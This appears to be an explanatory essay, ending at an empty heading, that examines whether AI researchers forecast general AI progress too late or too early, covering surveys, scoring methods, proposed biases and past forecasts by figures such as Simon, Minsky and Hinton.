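# Whether AI specialists underestimate general AI progress

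## The claim that AI specialists miss the wider trend

Some critics hold that AI specialists are poor guides to the field as a whole, because each of them looks closely at only one part of it. Specialists here are researchers who work on technical problems within AI, such as those who publish at machine learning conferences. Few people know the technology better, and most of the large surveys that forecast AI progress have gone to them. These forecasts estimate when AI systems will reach some level of ability, or how able they will be by some date. Researchers have collected them in surveys since at least 2009, and more recently in forecasting tournaments. Governments and companies use them to judge how much time they have to prepare.

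80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most or all intellectual tasks. It makes a mild version of the claim, arguing that a researcher can be a published specialist in one kind of algorithm and still be bad at thinking about trends across the field. Hoskins (2023) argues more bluntly in *Why AI experts' jobs are always decades from being automated* that academics built careers on novel methods while the strongest systems improved mainly through scale, and that researchers who extrapolate from their own slow progress may be the last to notice rapid growth. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* extends the worry to anyone who forecasts from present systems, because they tend to picture future AI as present AI that can do slightly more.

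*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025), which reports the largest survey of AI researchers up to 2023, argues that familiarity with the technology and its past puts researchers in a good position to make educated guesses, although they are experts in AI research and not in AI forecasting. Other critics think specialists forecast advances too early. AI as Normal Technology's *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?* blames narrow work for this error too, because researchers who stay in one domain need not think about how domains differ, and so expect success to carry over where it will not. An early example is a 1957 talk, cited by Open Philanthropy (2016), in which the AI pioneer Herbert Simon expected machines to handle, within "a visible future", the whole range of problems the human mind had taken on.

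### Three claims that need separate evidence

The critics claim that specialists forecast too late, that their narrow work is the reason, and that some other group forecasts better. Any of these claims could be true while another is false. Suppose that in 2020 a research group asks people when an AI system will first pass a certain country's bar exam. The specialists' median forecast is 2032, while practised forecasters with no background in AI say 2035 and the public says 2045. If a system passes in 2025, the specialists' forecast is seven years late but still the closest, so a reader who relied on another group instead would have been further off.

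The example doesn't show why the specialists were wrong. To test whether narrow work caused the error, the research group could compare its specialists who work on a single problem, such as speech recognition, with those who train general-purpose models. If both kinds of specialist predicted 2032, breadth of work made no difference, and the error must come from something they shared, perhaps a low estimate of spending on computers. If those who train general-purpose models predicted 2026, narrowness would be a more plausible cause, but still unproven. They may also have seen unreleased systems, or may have chosen that work because they already expected fast progress.

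Forecasts based on broad trends can also be too late. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra used the growth of computing power across the whole industry to estimate when AGI would arrive. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) finds that most of her assumptions have held up, but that her central date, in the 2050s, now looks some twenty years too late. That verdict rests on what informed people expect today, since AGI in her sense has not arrived.

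If specialists expect AI advances later than they happen and no other group forecasts better, a reader should keep using their forecasts but move the dates earlier. If another group is reliably more accurate, the reader should use that group's forecasts instead. The cause of the specialists' error matters most to someone deciding which specialists to ask.

### Whose forecasts people compare

Specialists know how the systems work and which methods have already failed. Grace and colleagues note that specialists may lack general forecasting skill and knowledge of the non-technical factors that affect progress. Hoskins adds that academics often cannot test the strongest systems before release.

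Subject experts, such as mathematicians or virologists, are experts in the field an AI system is tested on. They know what makes a task hard and what a good answer looks like, but they may never have used a current model. AI as Normal Technology argues in their favor that people outside a profession see only its visible activity and are poorly placed to predict what automation will do to it.

Superforecasters are people researchers have picked for their accuracy in past forecasting tournaments, usually on geopolitical questions. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026), a 2015 study led by Barbara Mellers found that superforecasters could tell 300 days ahead which events would happen as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. It is less certain that this skill carries over to AI. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles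 of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, lists superforecasters' imperfect fit for long-term questions as one of the difficulties, and 80,000 Hours points out that practice on near-term current events may not help with radically new ones.

Leaders of AI companies know the most about unreleased systems, but they also have an incentive to impress investors. Their forecasts can be hard to check. In January 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that AGI would probably come during Donald Trump's second term, but nobody can judge that forecast without first agreeing on what counts as AGI. Members of the public mostly know AI from the news and their own use, so their forecasts are mainly useful as a baseline for testing whether any kind of expertise improves accuracy.

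In practice, the labels are looser than in this list. In *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting surveys and tournaments, describes a panel of experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The experts are 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Fewer than half of them could be specialists in the sense used here, so the panel's "expert median" is not a specialist median. Superforecasters also differ among themselves. Samotsvety, a forecasting team with an excellent record, has studied AI closely and has members who were already interested in it, so it is hard to tell whether skill, knowledge or prior enthusiasm produced its much earlier dates. For such reasons, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends that organisers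 score each type of forecaster separately on questions six to 24 months out before anyone decides how much weight to give their long-range forecasts.

### What general capability means and how to score it

General capability is the range and difficulty of the tasks that one AI system can do, not its score on any one task. The broadest version in common use is Grace and colleagues' high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. HLMI has not arrived, so nobody can yet score forecasts of its date. Forecasters therefore turn general capability into smaller questions whose answers will become known.

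The simplest thing to forecast is a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems, by a given date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* covers forecasts of the best accuracy that any system will reach by 2030 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. Such forecasts are easy to check but also easy to get wrong, because scores do not rise in a straight line. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) says some of his own forecasts were too slow because he treated going from 2% to 4% as equivalent to going from 10% to 12%, when at the low end of a scale it is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%.

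A dated milestone is a described achievement, such as folding laundry or writing a song that listeners cannot tell from a famous artist's. Grace and colleagues gave each respondent four such tasks out of 39 and collected three probability-year pairs for each task. Half of the respondents estimated probabilities for fixed years, and the other half estimated years for fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%). The fixed-years method tended to produce later dates. The team then fitted a curve to each person's three pairs and averaged the curves. The headline year is when the average curve reaches 50%.

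The wording of a forecasting question strongly affects whether a milestone counts as met. Grace and colleagues count a task as feasible when one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to, so a milestone may be met without anyone having built the system, and two fair judges can disagree on whether it has been. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel estimated the chance that AI will "substantially assist" in solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of very hard mathematical problems. AI could meet that condition well before it solves such a problem alone.

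The newest measure is task length. METR, an AI evaluation group in Berkeley, times human programmers on software tasks, then estimates the length of task that a system can finish at a given success rate, generally 50% or 80%. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives lengths of about 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Because one unit covers both easy and hard tasks, a forecaster can extend the trend. But METR's margin of error on the 12-hour figure ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, leaving little to establish its upper limit.

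Lee also objects that the tasks are self-contained and easy to check, whereas much real work is neither. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares METR's chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google and concludes that it greatly overstates the length of the real research tasks that AI can handle. If he is right, someone who forecast too little progress on the chart may have been about right on the work it is meant to represent.

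### Errors, scores and systematic errors

A median forecast can also mean the date by which one person thinks an event is as likely as not to have happened. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* uses the term in this sense to judge an early survey. An event that happens before its median date does not by itself show that the forecast was mistaken. Over many unrelated questions, about half of the events should happen before a good forecaster's median dates.

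When forecasts take the form of probabilities, the usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Here N is the number of questions, p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 10% forecast scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 if the event happens and 0.01 if it does not. Over five questions with 10% on each, the average is 0.17 if one event happens and 0.49 if three do. Always answering 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, so a forecaster who scores above 0.25 has done worse than someone who knows nothing and always answers 50%.

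The Brier score does not show whether forecasts are too early or too late, so Levermore (2023) added a test in his analysis of a 2016 survey. He recalculated the score as if the specialists had put every milestone later by a factor of 1.5, and then sooner by the same factor. A clear improvement in one direction would have suggested systematic error, meaning error in the same direction across many questions, but both shifts made the score worse.

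A single surprise is weak evidence that AI specialists tend to underestimate progress. A forecaster who correctly gives a 10% probability to each of ten unrelated events will see at least one of them happen about 65% of the time. Four or more would happen only about 1% of the time, so that result would be evidence that the forecaster's probabilities were too low.

Questions about AI, however, are usually related. If ten events all depend on whether computing power grows unusually fast, and that has a 10% chance, then all ten happen together 10% of the time and should count as one surprise. Suppose a milestone needs a million times more computing power than is available now. Threefold growth a year closes the gap in about twelve and a half years, and tenfold growth closes it in six, so a forecaster who assumes the lower rate when the higher one holds will predict every milestone of this kind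 too late. Todd describes something similar in his own forecasts. In early 2025 he could not tell whether a recent speed-up would last, often set his forecasts halfway between the faster and slower trends, and underestimated progress on several measures when the faster trend held.

A tally of milestones already reached also overstates the share of forecasts that were too late, because these errors show up sooner than forecasts that were too early. If the median forecast for a milestone is 2035 and a system reaches it in 2026, the error is clear in 2026. If the milestone takes until 2045, the error isn't clear until 2035 has passed. Questions with a fixed closing date, such as a benchmark score at the end of a given year, avoid this problem.

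### Inside and outside views

Forecasters distinguish the inside view, which relies on the details of the case at hand, from the outside view, which relies on how similar cases turned out. AI Impacts' *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* gives the standard example. People who directly estimate when they will finish a project tend to name a date much too soon, and they do better if they look at how long similar projects took. AI researchers who are asked in a survey for the year of human-level AI will probably take the inside view. Their answers can be used to form an outside view if they are instead asked how far their own area has come during their years in it and how far it has left to go.

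The inside view usually biases forecasts toward dates that are too early, so it doesn't explain why specialists would be late. In a review of forecasting models, Epoch AI found that the inside-view models gave earlier dates than the outside-view ones. It also classed Cotra's calculation as an inside view, even though the calculation covers the whole industry, so a forecaster can take the inside view without having a narrow focus. Outside-view forecasts vary with the past cases the forecaster picks. The record of AI pioneers' promises suggests later dates than the record of growth in computing power does.

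## How a specialist's position can push a forecast late or early

The inside view usually makes forecasts too early, so critics who think specialists forecast AI progress too late have to identify a stronger influence in the opposite direction that comes from a specialist's situation. They have proposed about half a dozen, from the slow pace of a single research problem to a lack of access to the best systems. Other writers have proposed influences that make specialists' forecasts too early. Nearly all of these sound plausible, so for each one it helps to ask how it would change a specialist's forecast and what evidence would count against it.

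### Slow progress on one's own problem

A researcher who has spent ten years teaching computers to translate rare languages knows how little each new method added. If she assumes the rest of AI is advancing at the same speed, but other areas are moving faster, her forecast for general capability will be too late. Even a careful researcher can make this mistake, because her own problem is the only one she has detailed evidence about.

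The economist Robin Hanson asked AI researchers how far their own subfields had come in twenty years. According to AI Impacts' summary of the answers, most subfields had covered only five or ten percent of the distance to human-level ability, with little sign of acceleration. At that pace, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years. But when surveys asked AI researchers directly when human-level AI would arrive, they said in thirty or forty years. So specialists saw slow progress in their own areas, but they don't seem to have extrapolated directly from it in their forecasts.

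AI Impacts offers several explanations for the mismatch. Hanson asked only a few people, in conversation, and may have prompted answers that agreed with his own views. Researchers may also expect a handful of fast-growing subfields to produce human-level AI without much help from the slow ones. If they do, they already have the wider view that critics say they lack.

Comparing subfields would test the idea better. If slow progress on their own problems determines specialists' forecasts, researchers in slow areas should give later dates for high-level machine intelligence than researchers in fast areas. If the two groups give about the same date, something else is causing any lateness.

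### A pace learned in earlier years

Researchers with a broad view of the field can still misjudge its speed if their experience is out of date. Hoskins points out that many heads of academic laboratories trained when neural networks barely worked, there were few engineers, and a single bug could delay a system by months. They concluded that machine learning was a slow field. Companies have since hired thousands of engineers and designed special hardware, so anyone who projects the old pace forward will underestimate how fast the field now moves.

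In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017), who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, explains why daily experience may not correct the mistake. He asked people on Twitter how many years pass before one computer science student can do in a week anything that the whole research community could once do with neural networks. The most common answer was five. Few specialists feel this speed-up, because they are paid to work at the edge of what is possible, where the work always feels hard. Yudkowsky suspects that when specialists say AGI is decades away, they are estimating how long it would take to build with their current tools.

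There is a little evidence that experience affects forecasts. In *Do AI Experts Exist?*, Peter (2017), an investor who blogs about AI, notes that experienced researchers in a 2016 survey expected human-level AI later than new researchers did. The experienced researchers may have learned to expect slow progress in slower years. Or the boom may have attracted newcomers who already expected quick results, and Peter suspects that some of them were chasing fads. Separating these explanations would require surveying the same people again after several fast years. If experienced researchers revised their dates as quickly as everyone else, an outdated sense of pace could not explain the difference between the two groups.

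The effect also depends on when a person entered the field. A researcher who started during the rapid growth of the 2010s and 2020s has learned to expect fast progress, and would forecast too early if spending on AI levelled off.

### Judging future systems by what present ones fail at

Specialists spend more time than most people with AI systems that make stupid mistakes. Yudkowsky lists this among the reasons that heads of AI laboratories give in popular articles for thinking AGI is far off. Ege Erdil argues in an essay for Epoch AI that people who picture future AI as a slightly better version of today's overlook the tasks that no current system can do at all, which he says have mattered most.

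Erdil's main illustration is a table that Andrew Ng, a leading AI researcher, published in 2016 to show what AI could do. It does not list reading comprehension, question answering, image generation, programming or mathematics, which had become the most prominent abilities by 2025. Ng was describing the systems of his day and made no forecast, so the table doesn't show that he was wrong, only how little a person could have learned about 2025 from an accurate account of AI in 2016.

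The error can enter an economic forecast through a single input. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. Erdil reconstructs the calculation roughly as follows. Language models can affect about 20% of tasks, weighted by wages, and automation would be worth the cost in about 23% of those, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks. If costs on these tasks fall by 15%, productivity on them rises by about 17.6%, and 4.6% of 17.6% is roughly 0.8%. The result depends on the 20% figure, which describes what language models could do around 2023. If AI came to affect 60% of tasks and nothing else changed, the result would be about 2.4%.

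Most of Erdil's cases come from economics, but he says AI researchers and futurists have often used another method, which starts from the brain. He estimates that evolution used at most 10^45 computing operations to find the brain's way of learning, while humanity has so far used between 10^26 and 10^30 on AI. He spreads the chance of finding an equally good method evenly over the remaining powers of ten. A thousandfold increase in computing by 2030 would cover three of the fifteen powers of ten between 10^30 and 10^45, or 20%. He halves this to allow for errors in the model, which gives a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030, though he expects the true figure to be higher.

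Using the brain as a yardstick does not reliably prevent late forecasts. Cotra's 2020 calculation used it and now looks too late. Erdil still sees a use for trend extrapolation, which he thinks often works better for tasks that AI already does with some competence than for tasks it cannot yet do. If his explanation is right, forecasters who extrapolate should be late mainly on abilities that did not exist when they made their forecasts. If they are equally late on scores that were already climbing steadily, their attention to present failures cannot be the main reason.

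### The belief that progress needs new ideas

A specialist may also forecast by listing the ideas that AI still lacks and guessing how long each will take to find. The forecast will be too late if larger computers and more data produce some of the missing abilities without those ideas.

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues that AI researchers have repeatedly underestimated general methods that rely on computing power. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which systems learn by trial and error, traces the mistake to the length of a research project. Available computing power hardly changes over a few years, so the quickest way to improve a system is to build in what people know about the task. Over a longer period, computing gets much cheaper, and general methods that can use the added power overtake the hand-built ones. In 1997, a program that relied on massive search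 defeated the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Most computer chess researchers had been working on programs that used human understanding of the game, and they dismissed the winner as "brute force". The same thing happened in Go about twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

Sutton chose the cases, and he was writing about which methods win, not when. His history shows that many specialists favored the wrong kind of idea, usually the kind they had already spent years on. It does not show that scale works without new ideas, because people also had to invent the search and learning methods.

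Doubt about scale was very common among specialists in 2022. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports the answers of 327 people who had recently published at least two papers in natural language processing (NLP), the handling of human language by computers. The survey ran in May and June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. Only 17% agreed that existing techniques, scaled up with the computing power and data that could exist this century, would be enough to solve practically any important problem in NLP. About half thought that some important problems would require explicit representations of linguistic structure, and 72% said that the field focused too much on scale.

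The survey also asked respondents to guess their colleagues' answers. On average, they guessed that 47% would agree with the statement about scale, the largest gap between guessed and actual answers in the survey. They also underestimated how many colleagues thought the field was too focused on scale, guessing 58%. An outsider who judged the field by its public arguments would probably also have thought specialists far more confident in scale than they were.

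The 17% figure does not measure how many respondents expected slow progress, because someone could reject the statement just by believing that one important problem would need a new technique. In the same survey, 57% agreed that recent large-scale models were significant steps toward AGI.

Similar doubts appeared three years later, when the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed 475 people for its report on the future of AI research. According to AAAI (2025), 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, report that 76% of the sample thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* presented this as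 a judgment on large language models, but the question covered all current approaches. AAAI also asked what share of symbolic methods, which use explicit rules and logic, would be needed for human-level reasoning, and 61.8% of those who gave an estimate said half or more.

Whether the doubters were wrong depends on what counts as a new idea. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* lists the discoveries behind modern language models, including training on human feedback in 2022 and step-by-step reasoning at the time of use in 2024. If these count as new ideas, the 2022 doubters were right that existing techniques would not be enough. But the new techniques arrived within about two years, so anyone who had concluded that progress would be slow was still mistaken. The post argues that AGI could be near even if it needs a new paradigm, because that paradigm may be only a small step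 from the current one. On its list, 43 years separate the discoveries of 1967 and 2010, and the next gaps are seven, five and two years. The list somewhat exaggerates the speed-up, since recent steps look larger to people who just lived through them.

Doubt that scale is enough makes a forecast late only when the forecaster also believes that new ideas come slowly. A survey could ask both whether something is missing and when somebody will find it. If doubters and believers give similar dates for the same milestones, the doubt has little effect on the forecasts, however common it is.

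### Careers, reputations and funders

Some explanations for late forecasts concern what specialists want to be true. Universities reward novelty, so if scale leads to AGI, Hoskins argues, most researchers will have built their careers on methods that nobody needs. Accepting an early date would mean accepting this, so he thinks most researchers prefer to believe that AGI is far away. He also thinks scientists who see theory as essential do not count engineering successes as real progress, so their forecasts leave these successes out.

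The NLP survey partly supports Hoskins' explanation. People who thought the field focused too much on scale also tended to think that private companies had too much influence over it. This was the strongest correlation between answers in different parts of the survey (0.43, where 1 is a perfect match). Among academics, 82% thought companies had too much influence, against 58% in industry. A threat to academic careers would explain these answers, but academics may also have good scientific reasons to dislike research that only a few companies can afford, and the survey doesn't show which came first. Hoskins' explanation would look weaker if researchers whose methods benefit from scale gave dates just as late as other researchers did.

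Specialists also have reputations to protect. AAAI's panel says the field went through several "winters", when funding and interest fell after researchers had promised too much. The community learned to be careful and to avoid speculating about the future. As an example of how far expectations lagged, the panel writes that even five years earlier most AI researchers would have laughed at the idea of guiding a leading system's behaviour with statements in plain English.

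Yudkowsky suspects that much public talk of distant dates is meant to sound sober and isn't based on a forecast. At a conference where a panel of famous researchers had agreed that AGI was very far off, he asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident could not happen within two years. After a silence, two answered. One named a robot that could empty a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other thought that scores on Winograd schemas, which test whether a system can tell what a pronoun refers to, would not rise from 50% to 60% to as high as 80% or 90%. A few months later a new method scored up to 70%, so the forecast still held when Yudkowsky wrote, but by a much smaller margin.

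The panel's silence may have been good judgement, and Yudkowsky credits its members with knowing how hard the question was. O'Donovan and colleagues cite research in the sociology of technology which predicts that people closest to a technology will be more uncertain about it than those one step removed. If that is the main effect of closeness, specialists should give wide ranges of dates, but not necessarily late ones.

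Rewards can also push forecasts the other way. Peter suggests that researchers want to persuade funders that AI can solve problems within a career, but also to reassure voters that machines won't soon take their jobs. He uses this to explain a puzzling result in the 2016 survey, in which researchers expected AI to beat humans at every task in about 45 years but expected the automation of all jobs to take about 120. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay gives a simpler explanation. People asked about all jobs had first estimated when machines would take over several specific occupations, including one they expected to be automated especially late, and they probably kept their last answer consistent with the earlier ones. This explanation doesn't assume dishonesty, and it fits an anonymous survey better, because respondents gain little by pleasing funders there. Comparing the same specialists' public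 and anonymous forecasts would show how much reputation matters.

### No access to unreleased systems

Academics who cannot test the strongest systems before release have to judge the state of AI from small models or older public ones. If they treat the public systems as the current frontier, they underestimate what AI can already do, and their forecasts come out late even if their reasoning is otherwise sound.

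Yudkowsky argues more broadly that a breakthrough depends on what the best-informed people know, while everyone else judges how far off it is by what they know themselves. He notes that in 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he produced one.

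These examples suggest that lack of access does not explain large forecasting errors. Wright and Fermi were at the front of their fields and were still badly wrong two or three years before the breakthroughs. Their position helped them only once the solution was in sight. Yudkowsky accepts this and doubts that anyone can confidently time such events more than a year or two ahead.

If companies hold their best systems for several months before release, an outsider who knows nothing about those systems is several months behind. That delay could make a forecast of next year's benchmark scores wrong, but it can't explain a twenty-year error in the date of human-level AI. If lack of access is important, outsiders' forecasts should move sharply toward those of company researchers each time a company releases a new system. If the gap stays the same after release, it must have another cause.

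### Optimists choose the field

The influences that push forecasts early start before a specialist's training. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that people who expect fast progress in AI are more likely to make a career of it. Within the field, those who think human-level AI is feasible soon are also more likely to work on AGI directly. Specialists' average forecasts will therefore be earlier than those of a random group of people who learned the same facts.

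AI Impacts looked for bias linked to forecasters' fields in public predictions collected by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The median AGI researcher predicted general AI about two decades earlier than the median AI researcher outside AGI, and people outside the field predicted it several decades later still, although these groups were small and hard to classify. Since other causes could produce the same gaps, AI Impacts treats the gaps as an upper limit on the bias. It concludes that published predictions, most of which come from AI and AGI researchers, are probably too early by on the order of decades.

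That conclusion depends on how one interprets a disagreement. The data show that the groups differ, but not which is right, and AI Impacts concedes that greater knowledge could explain the difference. Perhaps AGI researchers gave earlier forecasts because they understood something that others missed. Only outcomes can settle this, and there are none yet for human-level AI.

Other evidence on whether selection affects forecasts is mixed. In the 2024 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, fewer than 1% of more than 4,000 AI researchers agreed that AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, while 36% of the British public gave that answer in 2023. The field clearly includes optimists, but people can be optimistic about AI's benefits without expecting it soon. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, found that the most common forecast among both experts and non-experts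 put AI 15 to 25 years away. If selection moved specialists' dates by decades, the two groups' most common forecasts should have differed.

Money also usually pushes forecasts early, because a company that wants investors or a laboratory that wants a grant gains from the belief that success is near. But a company may also gain from doubts about scaling models. IBM's *Beyond big models* quotes Francesca Rossi, the IBM researcher who led the AAAI study, on the need to "think beyond just scaling models", and the same article presents IBM's own work on structured reasoning. Rossi may be right, and many specialists share her view. An employer's interest is not a reliable clue to whether a forecast is late or early.

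### Early forecasts whose dates have passed

Some of the best-known AI forecasts came from the field's leading figures and were much too early. According to *Timeline of AI timelines*, Herbert Simon wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1967 Marvin Minsky, a founder of the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote that people would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence "within a generation". The website Boys Who Cried AI counts a generation as thirty years and marks the forecast as failed in 1997. It also lists a bolder forecast, with a deadline of 1978, that a magazine attributed to Minsky in 1970. The 1967 statement is better evidence because Minsky later disputed the 1970 quotation, according to Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines*.

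Attachment to one's own method explains these forecasts fairly well. Simon had helped write Logic Theorist, one of the first AI programs, and such programs could do things that looked like the hard part of human thought. He and Minsky seem to have assumed that similar methods would achieve the rest. But I. J. Good, a British mathematician and former wartime codebreaker who had not built AI programs of his own, also wrote in 1965 that people would more likely than not build an "ultraintelligent machine" within the twentieth century. Something more general than pride in a method must therefore have been at work, perhaps the excitement of the period.

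At a machine learning conference in Toronto in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do the job better within five years, or ten at most, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) recounts in *Fortune*. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, recalls that Hinton spoke with great confidence and that neither Sutton nor Yoshua Bengio, another leading researcher, challenged him on stage. The forecast seemed to follow from deep learning's first great successes with images, which had come only recently.

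Radiologists are still in demand. Quiroz-Gutierrez puts their average pay in 2025 at $571,000, and CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* cites an official projection that employment in American radiology will grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, against 3% for all occupations. Hinton was therefore wrong about jobs, but he was much closer to right about what AI can do. Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs* says that AI now matches or exceeds human radiologists. Gans also separates the prediction from Hinton's advice to stop training people. The case is weak evidence that specialists expect AI abilities too early, and better evidence that a person can know the technology well and still misjudge its effect on a profession.

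Company leaders have missed shorter deadlines. In April 2019 Elon Musk told Tesla's investors that more than a million of its cars would be working as robotaxis the following year, but at the end of 2020 the company had none in service. In April 2024, by which time he also ran an AI company, he guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025. That date has passed, although "smarter" is vague enough that people could dispute whether he was right. Both forecasts suited his companies, but a confident temperament would explain them equally well, since he had also made optimistic promises about many other products. Musk is not a specialist in the sense used here.

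It is hard to infer a general tendency from such cases. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, asks whether forecasters should adjust their present views to correct for patterns in earlier predictions. Estimating the size of that correction requires forecasts that came true as well as those that failed. Keenable and Boys Who Cried AI selected forecasts that had failed by their deadlines, so their lists can't show how often specialists are too early. Yudkowsky's examples have the opposite problem, because he chose Wright and Fermi for forecasts that were too late.

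### Which influences come from narrow work

Suppose a specialist moves from a university group working on translation to a company that trains general-purpose models. She now sees progress on many tasks at once, so slow progress on one problem should distort her forecasts less. She can also use unreleased systems, and the success of larger models no longer threatens her career. But she keeps the sense of pace she learned earlier, still works every day with systems that make mistakes, and still belongs to a field that attracted optimists. Her new employer also profits from excitement about AI.

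Of the proposed influences, only attention to one slow problem and attachment to one method depend on narrow work. Attachment to a method can make a forecast too late or too early. It made the computer chess researchers slow to accept massive search, while Hinton's confidence in deep learning helped make his forecast about jobs too early. Knowing only that a researcher is narrow therefore isn't enough to tell in which direction their forecast will be wrong.

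University researchers often lack access to the newest AI systems and are rewarded for novelty, whether their research is narrow or broad. Many also work on narrow projects. If academics forecast later dates for general AI than company researchers do, any of these three factors could be the reason, and so could the companies' interest in early dates. A comparison of narrow and broad researchers therefore isolates the effect of narrow research only if both groups work for the same kind of employer.

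## When specialist judgement is a good guide to the future

The pressures on specialists can push their forecasts late or early, but their defenders think specialists' knowledge outweighs these pressures. They point out that specialists know things about AI that other people don't, such as what benchmarks measure, which test results to distrust, which obstacles are serious and what researchers are building now. This knowledge is more useful for some forecasts than for others.

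### What specialists know

Suppose a newspaper reports that an AI system scored 90% on a medical exam. A specialist may know that every question was multiple choice and that the system never had to get information out of a confused patient. A reader who doesn't know this could conclude that AI is about to replace doctors. Specialists can also recognise when a score is too low, for example because the testers gave the system none of the tools it would normally use.

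Test questions sometimes leak into the text that companies use to train their systems, so a system may remember the answers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports evidence of such leaks in widely used benchmarks. Suppose a system answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, including all 40 that had appeared online. It got only 40 of the other 60 right, or 67%. A forecaster who starts from 80% will predict too early a date for the system to reach any higher level.

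Specialists have a weaker record of judging obstacles. The computer chess researchers who dismissed massive search wrongly thought a program needed human understanding of the game. Specialists usually know which methods have failed and why. It is harder to predict whether the next method will fail for the same reason, although most outsiders can't answer either question.

People inside the leading AI companies know the most about work in progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* says these companies are best placed to track how far AI is speeding up AI research, which it treats as the most relevant early sign of rapid gains. 80,000 Hours judges that company leaders have been among the most accurate about recent progress, though too optimistic. But this is a reason to trust a small group with a financial interest in the answer, and that group excludes most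 of the researchers surveyed.

Some people who doubt that AGI is near ask why anyone should trust a minority of experts over the majority, or bloggers over people with expertise in AI or forecasting. The forecasts a person happens to hear are a biased sample, because people repeat a startling early date more often than a date in the next century. Anyone who relies on other people's guesses should therefore at least find out what a representative group thinks.

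This is a good argument against picking the forecasts one likes. It doesn't show that the majority is accurate, and some people who make the argument regard every AGI forecast as a guess, including the majority's. Asking a thousand specialists instead of ten adds little if they all rely on the same experience, and that experience may be of little help in predicting dates.

### Building AI and forecasting it

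The main reply to defenders of specialist judgement is that building AI and forecasting it are different skills. Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Timelines* (2021) that no field of experts studies when AI will become powerful enough to transform society. Open Philanthropy had produced several reports on the question, and no single job prepares a person for all the work they required, which included estimating the cost of training large systems, comparing those systems with brains, and examining the history of economic growth and of earlier excitement about AI.

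Karnofsky likens relying only on AI researchers for AI forecasts to relying on solar or oil companies for climate forecasts. An oil engineer knows the cost of drilling a well, but future emissions also depend on population, policy and the price of alternatives. He thinks AI forecasting is more like predicting an election than doing political science, because the aim is to get a particular answer right, not to explain how something works.

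His own estimates were nevertheless close to the specialists'. He put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036 and about 50% by 2060, while he read the latest survey of AI researchers as implying about 20% and 50% for the same years. He objected to treating their answers as sufficient, and he saw signs that they hadn't thought very hard about the question.

Grace and colleagues' survey partly supports that suspicion. Only 7.6% of their respondents said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people. The team finds this reassuring because it suggests the sample was not full of people with an ideological stake in the future of AI. It also means most respondents were answering a question they had rarely considered.

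The answers changed a great deal with the wording. In 2023, respondents who named a year for each probability put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those who gave a probability for each year put it 34 years away. A well-founded estimate of the time remaining should not double when the question is turned around. 80,000 Hours points to another oddity, which is that respondents as a group gave a 25% chance of AI doing every task better than people by the early 2030s, but the median respondent gave only a 5% chance of it being able to do an AI researcher's job by 2033. This contradiction may be smaller than it looks, because different people answered the two questions and the figures are different kinds of average.

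Grace and colleagues accept that their respondents do not seem to be accurate forecasters across the whole range of questions. They still value researchers' guesses, and they note that the average of many poor guesses can be fairly good. The objection that specialists are not forecasters doesn't refute this. Specialists may lack forecasting skill, but skilled forecasters may know too little about AI to use that skill well.

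### Tetlock's study of expert forecasts

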